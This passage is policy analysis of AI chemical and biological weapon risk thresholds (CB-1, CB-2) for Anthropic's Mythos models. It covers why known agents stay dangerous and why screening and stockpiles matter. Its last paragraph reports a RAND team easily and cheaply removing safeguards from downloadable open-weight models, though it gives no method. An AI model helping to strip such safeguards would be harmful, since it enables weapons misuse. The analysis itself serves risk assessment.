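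Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons is less certain for its strongest models. It concluded in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, and points out that the assessment depends on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it could identify was from May.

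The order of these thresholds is awkward for the argument from publicity, which treats a lack of novelty as reassuring. A known weapon works as well against the body as it did before anyone described it, so a model that has reached CB-1 can still be dangerous even if it is below CB-2. Because premise 4 fails here, premise 5, that a model cannot easily supply novelty, provides little reassurance even if it holds completely.

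Novelty still matters for defences other than the body's own. A known pathogen may be in screening databases, and doctors may have a test, treatment or vaccine for it. A new one could escape some of these defences, which is a good reason to keep a separate threshold for novel weapons. But protection against known threats depends on suppliers screening their orders and governments keeping vaccines and treatments in stock.

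Restricting a model's answers is also an uneven defence. A developer can filter requests while it runs the model itself, but it can no longer enforce those limits once it releases the model for anyone to download. Guerra's team at RAND tested several such models and found them comparable in capability to the leading closed ones. The team could remove their safeguards easily and at low cost.
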